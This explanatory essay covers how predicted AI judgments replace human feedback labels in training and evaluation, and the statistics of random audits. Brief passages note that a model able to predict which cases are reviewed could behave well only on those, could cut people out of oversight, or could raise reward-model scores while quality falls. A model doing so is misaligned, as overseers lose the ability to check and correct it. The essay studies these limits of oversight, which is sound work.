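# What happens to the supply of human feedback when predicted judgments replace actual ones

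## How predicted judgments take the place of human ones

Developers build chatbots and similar AI systems in two broad steps. They first train a language model on a very large body of documents to predict text. They then adjust it, in a stage they call post-training, so that its answers become useful, accurate and safe. For this second step, they need to know which answers people consider good. They can collect human labels, which are judgments that people actually made about a model's output, such as ratings or choices between two responses. Or they can have a second model estimate the label a person would have given, and use the estimate instead. This estimate, called a predicted judgment, takes far less time and money than a human label.

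Some tasks need neither human nor predicted judgments, because a program can check the answer to a sum or run the tests on a piece of code. Such a program can't check whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone or whether one explanation is clearer than another, so the developer has to rely on human or predicted judgments for those tasks.

### From human choices to a training signal

The standard way to train a model on human labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it in three stages. First, the model learns to follow instructions by training on example answers. Developers then train a reward model, which learns from human labels to score outputs. Finally, they use its scores to train the first model further.

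The labels usually come from comparisons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in its notice on model training that the model generates several responses to a prompt and human reviewers evaluate them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good one. Reviewers may also rate how strongly they prefer a response (Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie), but developers commonly keep only which response the reviewer chose and which the reviewer rejected. As Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, the chosen response only has to be better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

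To turn such choices into scores, developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score that the reward model gives response A, and r(B) for the score of response B to the same prompt. The probability that a person chooses A is then

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose the scores are 2 and 1. The formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that 73 people in 100 would choose A. Training compares this prediction with the label. If the person did choose A, the penalty is the negative logarithm of 0.73, which is 0.31. If the person chose B, it is the negative logarithm of 0.27, which is 1.31. The training algorithm adjusts the reward model to make the total penalty over all comparisons as small as it can,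 so a label that contradicts a confident prediction moves the scores more than one that agrees with it. Only the gap between two scores counts. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73 percent, and a score of 2 on its own does not mean that a response is good.

According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, this single number compresses many factors, including helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the labelers' habits and the design of the screen they used.

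The last stage trains the policy, the model whose outputs are being judged. The policy writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. No person has to read these responses. Even the original form of RLHF therefore uses predicted judgments, since human labels reach the policy only through the reward model's estimates.

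Developers keep the estimates tied to people by going back for more labels. Training changes how the policy writes, and Lambert reports that labels on responses from the current family of models work better than labels on other models' text. A typical contract with a labeling company provides a batch of labels each week for about six weeks. The buyer often throws away much of the early batches, because the two sides are still settling the instructions, and hopes to see the model improve by week four or five. Meta collected the labels for its Llama 2 model in 14 batches. Each new round of labeling requires money, planning and a working training system at the right moment, and substitutes for fresh labels reduce or remove those requirements.

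### What can stand in for a fresh label

The simplest substitute is the reward model that the developer already has. After collection stops, the reward model continues to score whatever the policy produces, and the only human input is the original comparisons. A team can also avoid collecting comparisons by downloading a reward model that somebody else trained, in which case the labels came from people judging another model's responses. A reward model still returns a score for any text when its labels are old, but the score may be wrong. Training a policy hard against a fixed reward model can also raise the score while quality falls, an effect known as overoptimization.

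An AI judge is a language model that developers prompt or fine-tune to evaluate outputs, and they can start using one without collecting comparisons for it. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines the basic form of an AI judge as a function that takes a response and a supplied context, such as instructions or a reference answer, and returns a verdict. According to the survey, human judgment has long been the reference standard for such verdicts, but it is slow and costly, and people disagree with one another. Developers now use judges' verdicts to compare models, reward policies in training and filter training data.

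In many systems the supplied context is a set of written principles. Anthropic introduced the best-known version, Constitutional AI, in 2022, and Lambert's *Lecture 7* describes its steps. People write the principles, for example that an answer should be truthful and should not encourage violence. The model answers a prompt and revises its answer to fit one principle after another, and developers fine-tune it on the final revisions. The predicted judgments come in a separate stage, where a model receives a prompt, some of the principles and two responses marked A and B, and outputs the letter of the response that fits the principles better. Early versions used the letter to which the model gave the higher probability, while newer judges write out their reasoning before the verdict. These verdicts replace human choices in training a reward model, and the rest of RLHF is unchanged.

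Here people write the principles before training and rewrite them when they want something different from the model. Someone still has to label some responses and compare those labels with the judge's to check whether the judge applies the principles as intended. Lambert passes on a rule of thumb from the early debates about the method that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. People make scattered mistakes, many of which cancel out over thousands of labels. Some studies have found that AI judges favor their own style of writing, a consistent bias that more verdicts from the same judge do not correct.

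Rubrics are more specific than principles. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt or one type of task, and the judge checks a response against each criterion. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks a museum curator to suggest five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. The hard rules require exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, with a short description of its significance. The softer criteria are clear organization and engaging language. Many rubrics also carry weights. Suppose an essential point counts 5, an important one 3, an optional one 1, and a common mistake −1. If the judge adds the weights, a response that makes the essential and optional points, misses the important one and commits the mistake scores 5 + 1 − 1 = 5, out of a possible 9.

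An expert writes such a rubric once per prompt, before training, and the judge can then score any number of responses to that prompt. Developers need the expert again for new kinds of prompt, or when the facts of the field change. They can reduce this human input further by having a language model write the rubrics. Lambert reproduces an instruction that tells a model to act as the expert rubric writer and produce 7 to 20 weighted items for each science question. In such cases, a person may have written only a general rubric for the whole domain, or only the instruction itself.

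People still contribute under all of these methods, but their work is further removed from the outputs. A labeler has read the response, a rubric writer has read the prompt, and someone who writes a principle may have read neither. Manning, which publishes Lambert's book, says in its preview of the chapter on synthetic data that people still set the objectives and create the benchmarks.

### Five supply regimes

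In a hypothetical service, an AI judge scores 1,000,000 responses a week. People label 1,000 of them, or 52,000 a year. The operator could arrange the supply of labels in five ways, four of which can use the same yearly budget.

| Regime | When people label | What the service would do |
|---|---|---|
| Labels collected once | Before launch | Buy 52,000 labels, fit the judge or reward model, then stop |
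| Periodic refresh | In rounds, on current responses | Buy 13,000 labels each quarter and update the judge or reward model |
| Random audit | Continuously, on cases drawn at random | Label 1,000 responses a week, each response having a 1-in-1,000 chance |
| Escalated cases only | When a rule or a model picks out a case | Label the 1,000 responses a week on which the judge is least certain |
| No new labels | Never | Write principles or rubrics and let the judge score everything |

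Under the first and last regimes, nobody is labeling anything in the service's second year. A judge trained on labels from before launch has at least learned from people's choices about this service's responses. A judge built without new labels has only the written rules and whatever a general-purpose language model learned in its own training, which may include labels that another company collected for other purposes. Developers can also combine regimes, such as by refreshing a reward model every quarter and auditing it at random in between.

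In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026), Anthropic writes that it works with data work platforms whose workers help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". People therefore still compare responses for one leading laboratory. The card's sections on training data and crowd workers do not give the number of labels, the dates of collection or how Anthropic chooses what workers see. The description would fit a periodic refresh, an audit or a system of escalation.

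DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, has moved much further from human labels. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for tasks a program cannot check, the laboratory has dropped the conventional reward model, which needs extensive human annotation. Instead, it prepares training data with rubrics and uses the policy as the judge, training the same model to answer and evaluate at the same time. DeepSeek says this takes "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". The method therefore falls somewhere between collecting labels once and collecting no new ones, but DeepSeek's account of it does not give the size of the set or when people made it. NVIDIA, which hosts the model, lists its training labeling as "Undisclosed".

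Moonshot, another Chinese laboratory, combined existing preference labels with rubrics when it trained its Kimi K2 model. According to a published summary of the technical report, *Kimi K2*, Moonshot first fine-tuned the model as a critic on a mixture of open-source and in-house preference data. The critic then compared the model's responses in pairs against several sets of rubrics, some of which people had annotated.

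Smaller teams often rely indirectly on labels that were collected once. Lambert writes that many newcomers skip human data altogether and use AI feedback or an existing reward model. Those who want human labels can use the HelpSteer datasets, which NVIDIA collected and released, but these datasets stay fixed as models change.

The evidence for escalation comes from research. Lambert cites two 2025 studies in support of having people label the hard comparisons and AI label most of the rest, but does not name a laboratory that trains its models this way. Random audits are even harder to find in public documents. For example, Anthropic lists safety evaluation among its tasks for crowd workers, but does not say there whether they rate a random sample or selected cases.

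California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data. According to the text in ETO AGORA's archive of AI legislation, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, they must state when the data was collected, whether collection is continuing, and whether they use synthetic data, meaning data generated by a model. The law firm Perkins Coie also lists the types of labels and a general range for the number of data points. The first disclosures gave little detail. OpenAI's was a short summary that touched on each of the statute's 12 categories. According to Goodwin (2026), another law firm, both OpenAI and Anthropic named general categories such as human evaluators and synthetic data without identifying datasets. The disclosures show that both human and synthetic data went into a model, but not in what proportion.

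Lambert, who has commissioned human data for the company Hugging Face, says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He reports that leading laboratories treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. This gives them a reason to keep quiet about it, so their silence is poor evidence that they have stopped collecting it. Their silence also prevents outsiders from checking how well a finished model reflects the instructions its labelers received.

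In the invented service, human labels have become rare, because 999,000 responses a week receive only a predicted judgment. The labels may also be unrepresentative. If the operator sends people the cases on which the judge is least certain, the 1,000 labels describe difficult responses and give little direct information about those the judge scored confidently, including the ones it got wrong. The labels may be out of date too, since a reward model trained on January's labels will still be scoring responses in June. By then, the operator may have retrained the policy several times, and the people who labeled in January might choose differently.

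## Asking a person only now and then

A random audit deals with two of these problems, because its labels cover the whole range of responses and the newest are at most about a week old. But it still produces few labels. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who helped develop training on human feedback, has considered how few there could be. In his proposal, a system always acts on predicted judgments, and a person very rarely makes an actual one.

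### A coin flip before each decision

In *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano considers systems that trade assets or operate heavy machinery. Such a system can run without supervision, do only what a person tells it, or act while a person watches and can override it. He adds a fourth arrangement:

1. When the system needs human feedback on a decision, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a small probability, 0.001 percent in his example.
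2. On heads, the system sends the case and its context to a person, who may answer long after the decision. On tails, nobody sees the case.
3. Either way, the system predicts what the person would answer if the coin came up heads.
4. The system acts on this prediction as if the person had given the answer.

The predictor can learn from the person's actual answer even if it comes too late to change the decision. When the coin lands tails, the person isn't consulted, so the prediction is counterfactual. Christiano points out that making such a prediction takes no special ability. As long as the predictor can't tell how the coin will land, it only has to estimate what the person says when it lands heads.

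Christiano wants a person involved because people can't write down everything they want from such a system. A rule to buy any asset whose price will probably rise by tomorrow might lead the system to buy one that is frozen or legally problematic. A person who saw this would object, and a good predictor would predict the objection. He leaves people out of most decisions because their time is expensive and machines often have to act quickly. Because the answer can come late, the reviewer can think for longer, or a group can do the review instead. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that a good evaluation of a one-second decision could take several hours.

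In the invented service, the AI judge is the predictor. Christiano's coin would yield only 10 labels a week, against the random audit's 1,000.

### Why the labeled cases resemble the rest

In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano writes that when developers collect all their labels before release, the data becomes less relevant as conditions change and may contain patterns that don't hold in use. He proposes continuing to train on a random subset of the cases that arise in use, choosing each case only after the system has acted on it.

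Write x for a case together with the system's response, and q for the probability of heads. The coin lands without regard to x, so

P(x | labeled) = q × P(x) / q = P(x)

The q cancels because it is the same for every case. If 7 percent of the service's responses concern medicines, on average 7 percent of the labeled ones do too, and the same holds for features nobody has thought to measure. If the operator chose cases by the judge's confidence instead, q would vary with x and not cancel.

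Christiano concludes that a system that behaves well on the labeled cases must also behave well on the others. This guarantee is about how often the system errs. If people disagree with the judge on 50 of 1,000 randomly drawn responses, the judge is probably wrong on roughly 4 to 6 percent of the whole million, but the operator does not learn which ones.

The guarantee does not require an accurate judge, because the judge's quality affects only how many human labels the audit-based estimates need. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, compared random audits with the common practice of measuring a judge's error rates once and using them to correct all later scores. In their partly simulated test of four AI agents, the one-time correction biased an agent's estimated success rate by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked all four agents correctly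 in 250 runs. With random human audits, the largest bias stayed below 0.3 points. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) reports that its audit-based estimates stayed valid even when every judge failed on the same cases, about 8 percent of the total.

Christiano expects that most applications won't need the full scheme. He would be surprised if researchers ever had to choose cases with a cryptographically secure random number generator.

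### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use a rare random event for a different purpose. They consider the danger that an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, will change the outcomes it predicts. For example, investors who trust a prediction that a share price will fall may sell and make it fall.

In this design, an "erasure" occurs with a small probability. When it does, nobody reads the answer, and an automated system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. The oracle therefore maximizes its reward by predicting what happens when nobody reads its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains in causal terms that the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual state of the world, because that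 state has no effect on its reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction is published, the company earns 70 percent of what it would have earned if the prediction had stayed hidden, plus 60 percent of the prediction. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, a published prediction of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8, and a published prediction of 10.5 leads to a profit of 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on the hidden predictions but not on the published ones, because it had learned what companies earn when nobody sees its predictions.

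In both designs, feedback comes only from a few cases that the system can't predict. Christiano has a person study those cases, while Armstrong and O'Rourke make sure that nobody reads the answer in them. A forum post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, treats the two as versions of one method and adds the condition that the prediction must not influence the label. In the invented service, reviewers should therefore not see the judge's score before they give their own.

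*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a later variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the system uses for planning, so nobody has to hide a real answer. Christiano considers a similar step for his own scheme, in which the system would never consult a real person.

### Why the probability is not zero

A sufficiently capable predictor might estimate what a particular person would say after training as a reviewer, even if they never had that training. Christiano gives two reasons to keep asking real people. The predictor needs data about the reviewer's answers, and reviewers who are almost never consulted may forget what they are supposed to do. He considers staying in practice a very weak requirement, since one person could do it by reviewing a few decisions a day from a warehouse of thousands of machines.

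Christiano argues that a strong predictor needs very little of this data, because it can use whatever else it knows about people. If someone says "please be careful with those boxes", the predictor can work out, without labeled examples of dropped boxes, that they will object to a plan that involves dropping them. A weak predictor may need to consult people regularly, although many similar systems can share the answers. With a strong predictor, he says, any failure is either a prediction error or a mistake that would also have happened under human oversight.

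This argument concerns how much data a predictor needs to learn, but the operator also needs actual answers to check whether the predictor is strong. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a related result about calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model and a badly calibrated one can produce the same outputs and confidence scores, so in the worst case no method can tell them apart without true labels, including an AI judge that sees only inputs and outputs. The operator of a better predictor may therefore need fewer labels to train it but more to find its remaining errors.

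In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tested whether quick judgments could help predict slow ones. They gave volunteers two tasks. In the Fermi task, volunteers estimated the probability that one quantity was smaller than another, for example that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They answered within 15 seconds, could revise the answer over the next 60 seconds, and then had another 180 seconds to give a final answer. In the Politifact task, they judged whether a political statement was true, with periods of 30, 90 and 360 seconds, and could search the web. The researchers collected 18,577 judgments on the first task and 7,974 on the second.

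They then trained several algorithms to predict the final, slow judgments, and removed most of the slow judgments from the training data to see how much worse the predictions became. The table gives the lowest mean squared error that any of the ordinary algorithms reached. If someone answers 0.9 when the algorithm predicted 0.5, the squared error is 0.16.

| Slow judgments kept for training | Fermi | Politifact |
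|---|---|---|
| All | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| About 10 percent | 0.107 | 0.126 |
| About 3 percent | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| None (always predict 50 percent) | 0.138 | 0.137 |

With about 3 percent of the slow judgments, the algorithms kept roughly two-thirds of their advantage over a constant guess. This fits Christiano's expectation that a few careful judgments can help a lot, but supports it only weakly. Evans and colleagues call their dataset problematic, partly because the slow judgments differed less from the quick ones than they had hoped. One of the two best algorithms ignored the question's content and relied on other judgments of the same question, so it could not have predicted anything about a question that nobody had judged. Nearly every case in Christiano's scheme is of that kind.

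The researchers also tried language models, but struggled to avoid overfitting when training them on fewer than 2,500 questions per task. Today's models are far better at reading such questions, so the 2018 error figures are a poor guide to what a predictor could achieve now. Christiano suggests a test that developers could run with current models. They would record the circumstances of a decision, have people deliberate on it at length, and check whether an AI system or a person deciding quickly comes closer to the conclusion those people reach.

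### Errors too rare for the sample

Suppose the invented service's judge gives high scores to a certain kind of harmful answer, which makes up 1 in 10,000 responses. About 100 of these answers go out each week. Reviewers label 1,000 responses a week, so they see an average of 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1 of these answers a week, or one every ten weeks. In ten weeks, about 1,000 reach users, and there is a 37 percent chance that reviewers see none of them. With Christiano's 10 labels a week, the average wait to see one would be 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years.

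A week in which reviewers flag nothing is not very reassuring either. If the true error rate is p, the chance of drawing 1,000 clean responses is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.003. So after 1,000 clean labels, reviewers can be 95 percent confident only that the error rate is below about 0.3 percent, and there could still be almost 3,000 harmful answers a week. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 clean labels in a row. That would take 30 weeks, and the result would mean little if the operator had retrained the policy in the meantime.

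The labeled and unlabeled responses are still alike, as guaranteed, but 1,000 labels are too few to reveal such a low rate. Wang finds a similar limit for calibration, where errors in a model's confidence can't be detected when the number of labels times the error rate is below about 1. In this example the product is 0.1.

Random auditing also catches few errors directly. If reviewers check 0.1 percent of responses at random, they miss 99.9 percent of the errors on average. To miss only 5 percent, they would have to check 95 percent of responses. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) therefore send every low-confidence case to a reviewer and use random spot checks on the others to adjust the confidence threshold. Their bound on how far the share of missed errors can differ from its target includes the term 1/(γN), where γ is the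 spot-check probability and N is the expected number of errors so far. With γ at 0.001 and 100 errors a week, this term alone takes 100 weeks to fall to 10 percentage points.

Developers can also search for rare failures automatically. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful output, even if it usually produced a harmless one, and extrapolated from the ten riskiest queries to much larger numbers of queries. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts are sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test set.

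Another approach is to make a model produce examples of a rare behavior on demand, so that people can study them. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared methods for doing this on 21 tasks with a small model. Prompting took little compute, but its examples did not represent the behavior as it naturally occurs. Fine-tuning on real examples caught up with the methods that used less compute only after about a million runs of the model. No method produced representative examples with little compute.

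Both studies used behaviors that a program could recognize, mostly from particular words or characters. In the invented service, the judge fails to recognize the harmful answer, so an automatic search that relied on the judge would miss it.

According to *Deployment Simulation*, OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model to find which problems are likely to occur above a certain frequency in ordinary use. It uses targeted tests for rare but severe problems, where they work better.

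### What the scheme assumes

The guarantee holds only if the system can't predict which cases people will review. Otherwise it could behave well on those cases and differently on the rest. Choosing cases after the system has responded removes the most obvious clue. Conventional safety tests are more prone to this problem because their prompts often look like tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an account of the OpenAI method, reports that replayed conversations mostly lack signs of being a test. Christiano accepts that random consultation does not stop a system from cutting people out of the process if it has the motive and opportunity.

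The scheme also assumes that people can repair the harm after a delay. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if only the system's average behavior matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. He also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the largest difference that one decision can make, k the delay before the system can learn from new data, measured in decisions, and T the total number of decisions. The system's total shortfall, compared with one that does what people want, should then be at most a constant times

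ρ × k × √T

If T quadruples, this limit doubles, so the permitted loss per decision halves. The limit is useful only if ρ × k, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Mathematicians can prove such limits for simple learning problems, but for neural networks Christiano offers only an informal argument.

In the invented service, the delay includes the ten weeks or so before a reviewer sees the flaw, plus the time for retraining. That may be acceptable if the flaw is a clumsy greeting, but if it is advice to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, the service needs to check the answer before sending it.

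Finally, the reviewer has to be able to judge the case. In Kumar's example, an amateur chess player cannot evaluate a stronger player's move in a few minutes but may understand it after a few hours. If the system is far better than any person, extra time may not help, and a reviewer may criticize a decision that later turns out to be right. Christiano proposes that reviewers in this situation use other AI systems to help them evaluate. The reviewers' labels would then depend partly on those systems, and random sampling would not reveal a mistake that the reviewer and the assisting system both make.

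## How many human labels an evaluation still needs

A random audit that is too small to catch rare failures may still be large enough to measure an average, such as the share of a service's responses that people would accept. An AI judge can estimate that average over a million responses at little cost, but the estimate will be too high if the judge is more lenient than people. A small random set of human labels can correct the estimate, and statisticians have worked out how small the set can be.

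Many evaluators skip the correction. Kim (2026) writes in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that they commonly collect expert ratings on a convenience sample, check that the judge agrees with the experts often enough, and then rely on the judge alone. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge agreeing with people on 95 percent of responses can overstate one model's score by 5 percentage points and understate another's by 5. Without further information, such a judge can reliably rank only models that differ by more than 10 points. Leading models often differ by one or two, so ranking them would require agreement above 99 percent.

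### Correcting the judge's average

Suppose the judge in the invented service accepts 884,000 of a week's 1,000,000 responses, or 88.4 percent. People label a random 1,000 of them, with these results:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | 840 | 10 | 850 |
| People reject | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

On the labeled responses, people accept 85 percent and the judge accepts 88 percent. The average human-minus-judge gap is therefore −3 percentage points. The operator adds this gap to the judge's average over the whole week:

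0.884 + (0.850 − 0.880) = 0.854

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. It doesn't require knowing why the judge errs, because the random sample measures the average error directly. It's also more precise than using the human labels alone. People and the judge agree on 950 of the 1,000 responses, so the gap is zero for those responses, and the average gap varies less from sample to sample than the human acceptance rate does. The corrected figure has a 95 percent margin of error of about 1.4 points, compared with 2.2 points for the human labels alone. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 2,600 human labels.

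The same sum can be rearranged with a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on all responses − judge's average on labeled responses)

With λ = 1 this gives 0.850 + 0.004 = 0.854 again. The judge rated the labeled sample slightly worse than the week as a whole, so the operator raises the human average by 0.004. If the judge's verdicts are only weakly correlated with people's, the operator can lower λ toward zero and rely on the human labels. Dorner and colleagues give a formula for the best λ, which makes the estimate at least as precise as the human average. Here the best λ is about 0.87, and the 1,000 labels then give an estimate as precise as about 2,700 labels would give without the judge.

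Kim reaches almost the same estimate with missing-data statistics, treating the 999,000 unlabeled responses as records that lack a human rating. The method predicts a human rating for every response. If a person labeled the response, it adds the human rating minus the prediction, divided by the probability that the response would be chosen for labeling. The average of the results is called a doubly robust estimate because it is valid if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are correct. The operator sets the probabilities, so the estimate is valid however bad the judge is. With a 1-in-1,000 chance of selection, each labeled gap counts 1,000 times, and the correction is again −3 points.

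This correction can reverse a conclusion. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulates a developer comparing two sets of instructions for a tool that gives feedback on practice job interviews. The new instructions make the feedback better but shorter, and the judge gives longer feedback higher scores, even though it passed the usual check with an agreement score of 0.83 out of 1. After scoring 60 sessions under both sets, the judge puts the new instructions 0.08 points behind on a 25-point scale, effectively a tie. The developer then labels a random 15 sessions under each set, and the corrected estimate puts the new instructions 1.43 points ahead, close to the true gain of 1.5.

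In Arawjo's wider simulations with rating scales, uncorrected judge scores produced the most false findings when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call almost perfect. This is probably because a small consistent bias stands out more when there is little random noise. Arawjo therefore recommends correcting the scores however high the agreement is.

### Why more AI ratings stop helping

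Kim works out in advance how many human labels a study needs. Here n* is the number that an all-human study would need to reach the desired precision, n is the number of human labels in the mixed study, and N is the number of responses the judge rates. R² is the squared correlation between human ratings and the ratings predicted from the judge's. It measures the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge accounts for, from 0 for a useless judge to 1 for a perfect one.

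If σ² is the variance of the human ratings, the all-human study has a squared standard error of σ²/n*. The mixed study must match it. When each response has the same chance π of receiving a human label, Kim's condition is

σ²/n* = (σ²/N) × [1 + ((1 − π)/π) × (1 − R²)]

The 1 in the brackets is the uncertainty that would remain if people rated all N responses. The rest is the penalty for using predictions in place of most of their ratings. Since π is n/N, the condition simplifies to

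1/n* = R²/N + (1 − R²)/n

More AI ratings shrink only the term R²/N. When N is so large that this term vanishes, what remains is

n = n* × (1 − R²)

With n* = 200 and R² = 0.7, the minimum number of human labels is 200 × 0.3 = 60, however many AI ratings the study uses. With 2,000 AI ratings, the study needs 0.3 / (0.005 − 0.00035) human labels, which rounds up to 65. Increasing the AI ratings from 2,000 to a million would reduce that number by only about four. The table applies Kim's formula to other judges, again with n* = 200.

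| R² | Human labels with 400 AI ratings | With 2,000 AI ratings | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 190 | 182 | 180 |
| 0.4 | 150 | 125 | 120 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

Improving the judge therefore saves far more human work than collecting more verdicts from the same judge. The floor also rises with the precision required, since halving the margin of error quadruples n*. In the invented service, R² is about 0.63. To know the acceptance rate to within 1 point, the operator would need about 4,900 labels without the judge and 1,820 with it. Collecting those 1,820 labels would take nearly two weeks of audits.

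Arawjo's simulations broadly match the formula. At R² = 0.4, each human label counted as about 1.6 labels on average, and at 0.6 as about 2.3. At 0.2, the gain was 6 percent in the worst case, so Arawjo considers judges below that level not worth using. The formula also becomes unreliable with very few labels. Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each model or condition, and the accompanying software reports no corrected statistics below 15. Developers have to keep these labels separate from any they used to improve the judge's prompt. Otherwise the judge will look more accurate on the labeled responses than it is on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

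To plan a study, a researcher has to estimate R² from a pilot. If the pilot suggests 0.7 but the true value is 0.5, the 65 labels give the precision of about 126 human ratings instead of the expected 200. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low R².

R² may also differ between kinds of response. In a study that Kim cites, Aakriti Kumar and colleagues compared experts with language models on 21 aspects of empathic communication and found agreement scores from 0.17 to 0.86. An investigator can label more of the responses that the judge predicts badly. In Kim's example, the judge rates two groups of 500 responses, with R² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other, and the target is again n* = 200. The design that needs the fewest labels uses 94, with 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. A design that labels 150 from the first and 45 from the second also reaches the target, but it uses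 195 labels because most of them go to the group that the judge already predicts well.

That comparison overstates the usual gain. Labeling both groups at the same rate would take about 101 labels by Kim's formula, only seven more than the design that needs the fewest. Across the cases Kim tried, unequal rates saved at most 12.9 percent, and barely 2 percent when R² was 0.6 and 0.3. With unequal rates, each response still has a known chance of selection, unlike in a system that sends people only the cases that are difficult for the judge.

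### When the judge is no better than the model

Kim takes R² as given, while Dorner and colleagues ask how high it can be. They are interested in new models that may be better than any available judge. Their main theorem states that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can make human labels worth more than twice their number. An evaluation that needs 200 labels from people alone would still need at least 100. The theorem has four conditions:

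- People and the judge both give yes-or-no verdicts.
- People label a uniformly random sample.
- The estimate is unbiased and uses only the labels and verdicts, without modeling how they depend on the prompt.
- The judge agrees with people on at least half of the responses, but on no larger a share than the share that people accept.

The last condition treats the judge's agreement rate and the model's acceptance rate as comparable measures of ability. This is reasonable when judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, as in a multiple-choice test where the judge supplies the answer key.

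The proof starts from the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on the precision of unbiased estimates. Dorner and colleagues use it to show that no unbiased estimate is more precise than the weighted correction described above, so predicted judgments can multiply the effective number of labels by at most 1/(1 − R²). The remaining step is to show that R² can't exceed one half.

A short version of this step replaces each of the judge's verdicts with the probability that a person would accept the response. In the invented service, people accept 840 of the 880 responses that the judge accepts, so "accept" becomes 0.955. They accept 10 of the 120 that it rejects, so "reject" becomes 0.083. Using this probability, s, to predict the human label gives an expected squared error of s(1 − s). If the judge instead accepted at random with probability s, it would disagree with the person with probability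 2s(1 − s), which is twice the expected squared error.

Now let b be the share of responses that people accept, so the model's error rate is 1 − b. Under the theorem's conditions, the judge disagrees with people at least that often, and Dorner and colleagues prove that this remains true after the replacement. The squared error is then at least (1 − b)/2. The total variance of the human labels is b(1 − b), so the share that the judge leaves unexplained is

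1 − R² ≥ ((1 − b)/2) / (b(1 − b)) = 1/(2b) ≥ 1/2

In the invented service, the judge disagrees with people on 5 percent of responses and the model fails on 15 percent, so the judge is more accurate than the model and the limit of two doesn't apply. Suppose the operator improves the model until people accept 960 responses in 1,000. The judge wrongly rejects 40 of those and wrongly accepts 10 of the 40 bad ones, so it still agrees with people 95 percent of the time. But R² falls from 0.63 to 0.30, because there are fewer failures to find and the judge makes as many mistakes as before. As a result, 1,000 human labels are now worth about 1,400 instead of 2,700.

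A judge can even reach high agreement with people while providing no information. If people accept 95 percent of responses and the judge accepts a random 95 percent, the two will agree about 90 percent of the time. The judge's average will match the human average, but its verdicts won't reduce the number of human labels needed, because the operator can't know that the averages match without measuring the human one.

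Kim's larger savings are compatible with the theorem, but they require a judge that is clearly more accurate than the model. An R² of 0.7 makes labels worth up to 1/0.3, or 3.3, times their number. Dorner and colleagues extend their result to more accurate judges. If the judge makes ε times as many errors as the model, with ε no greater than 1, the limit is 2/ε. For yes-or-no labels, a factor of 3.3 therefore requires the judge to make at most 60 percent as many errors as the model. Even a judge that accurate may save less, because 2/ε is an upper limit.

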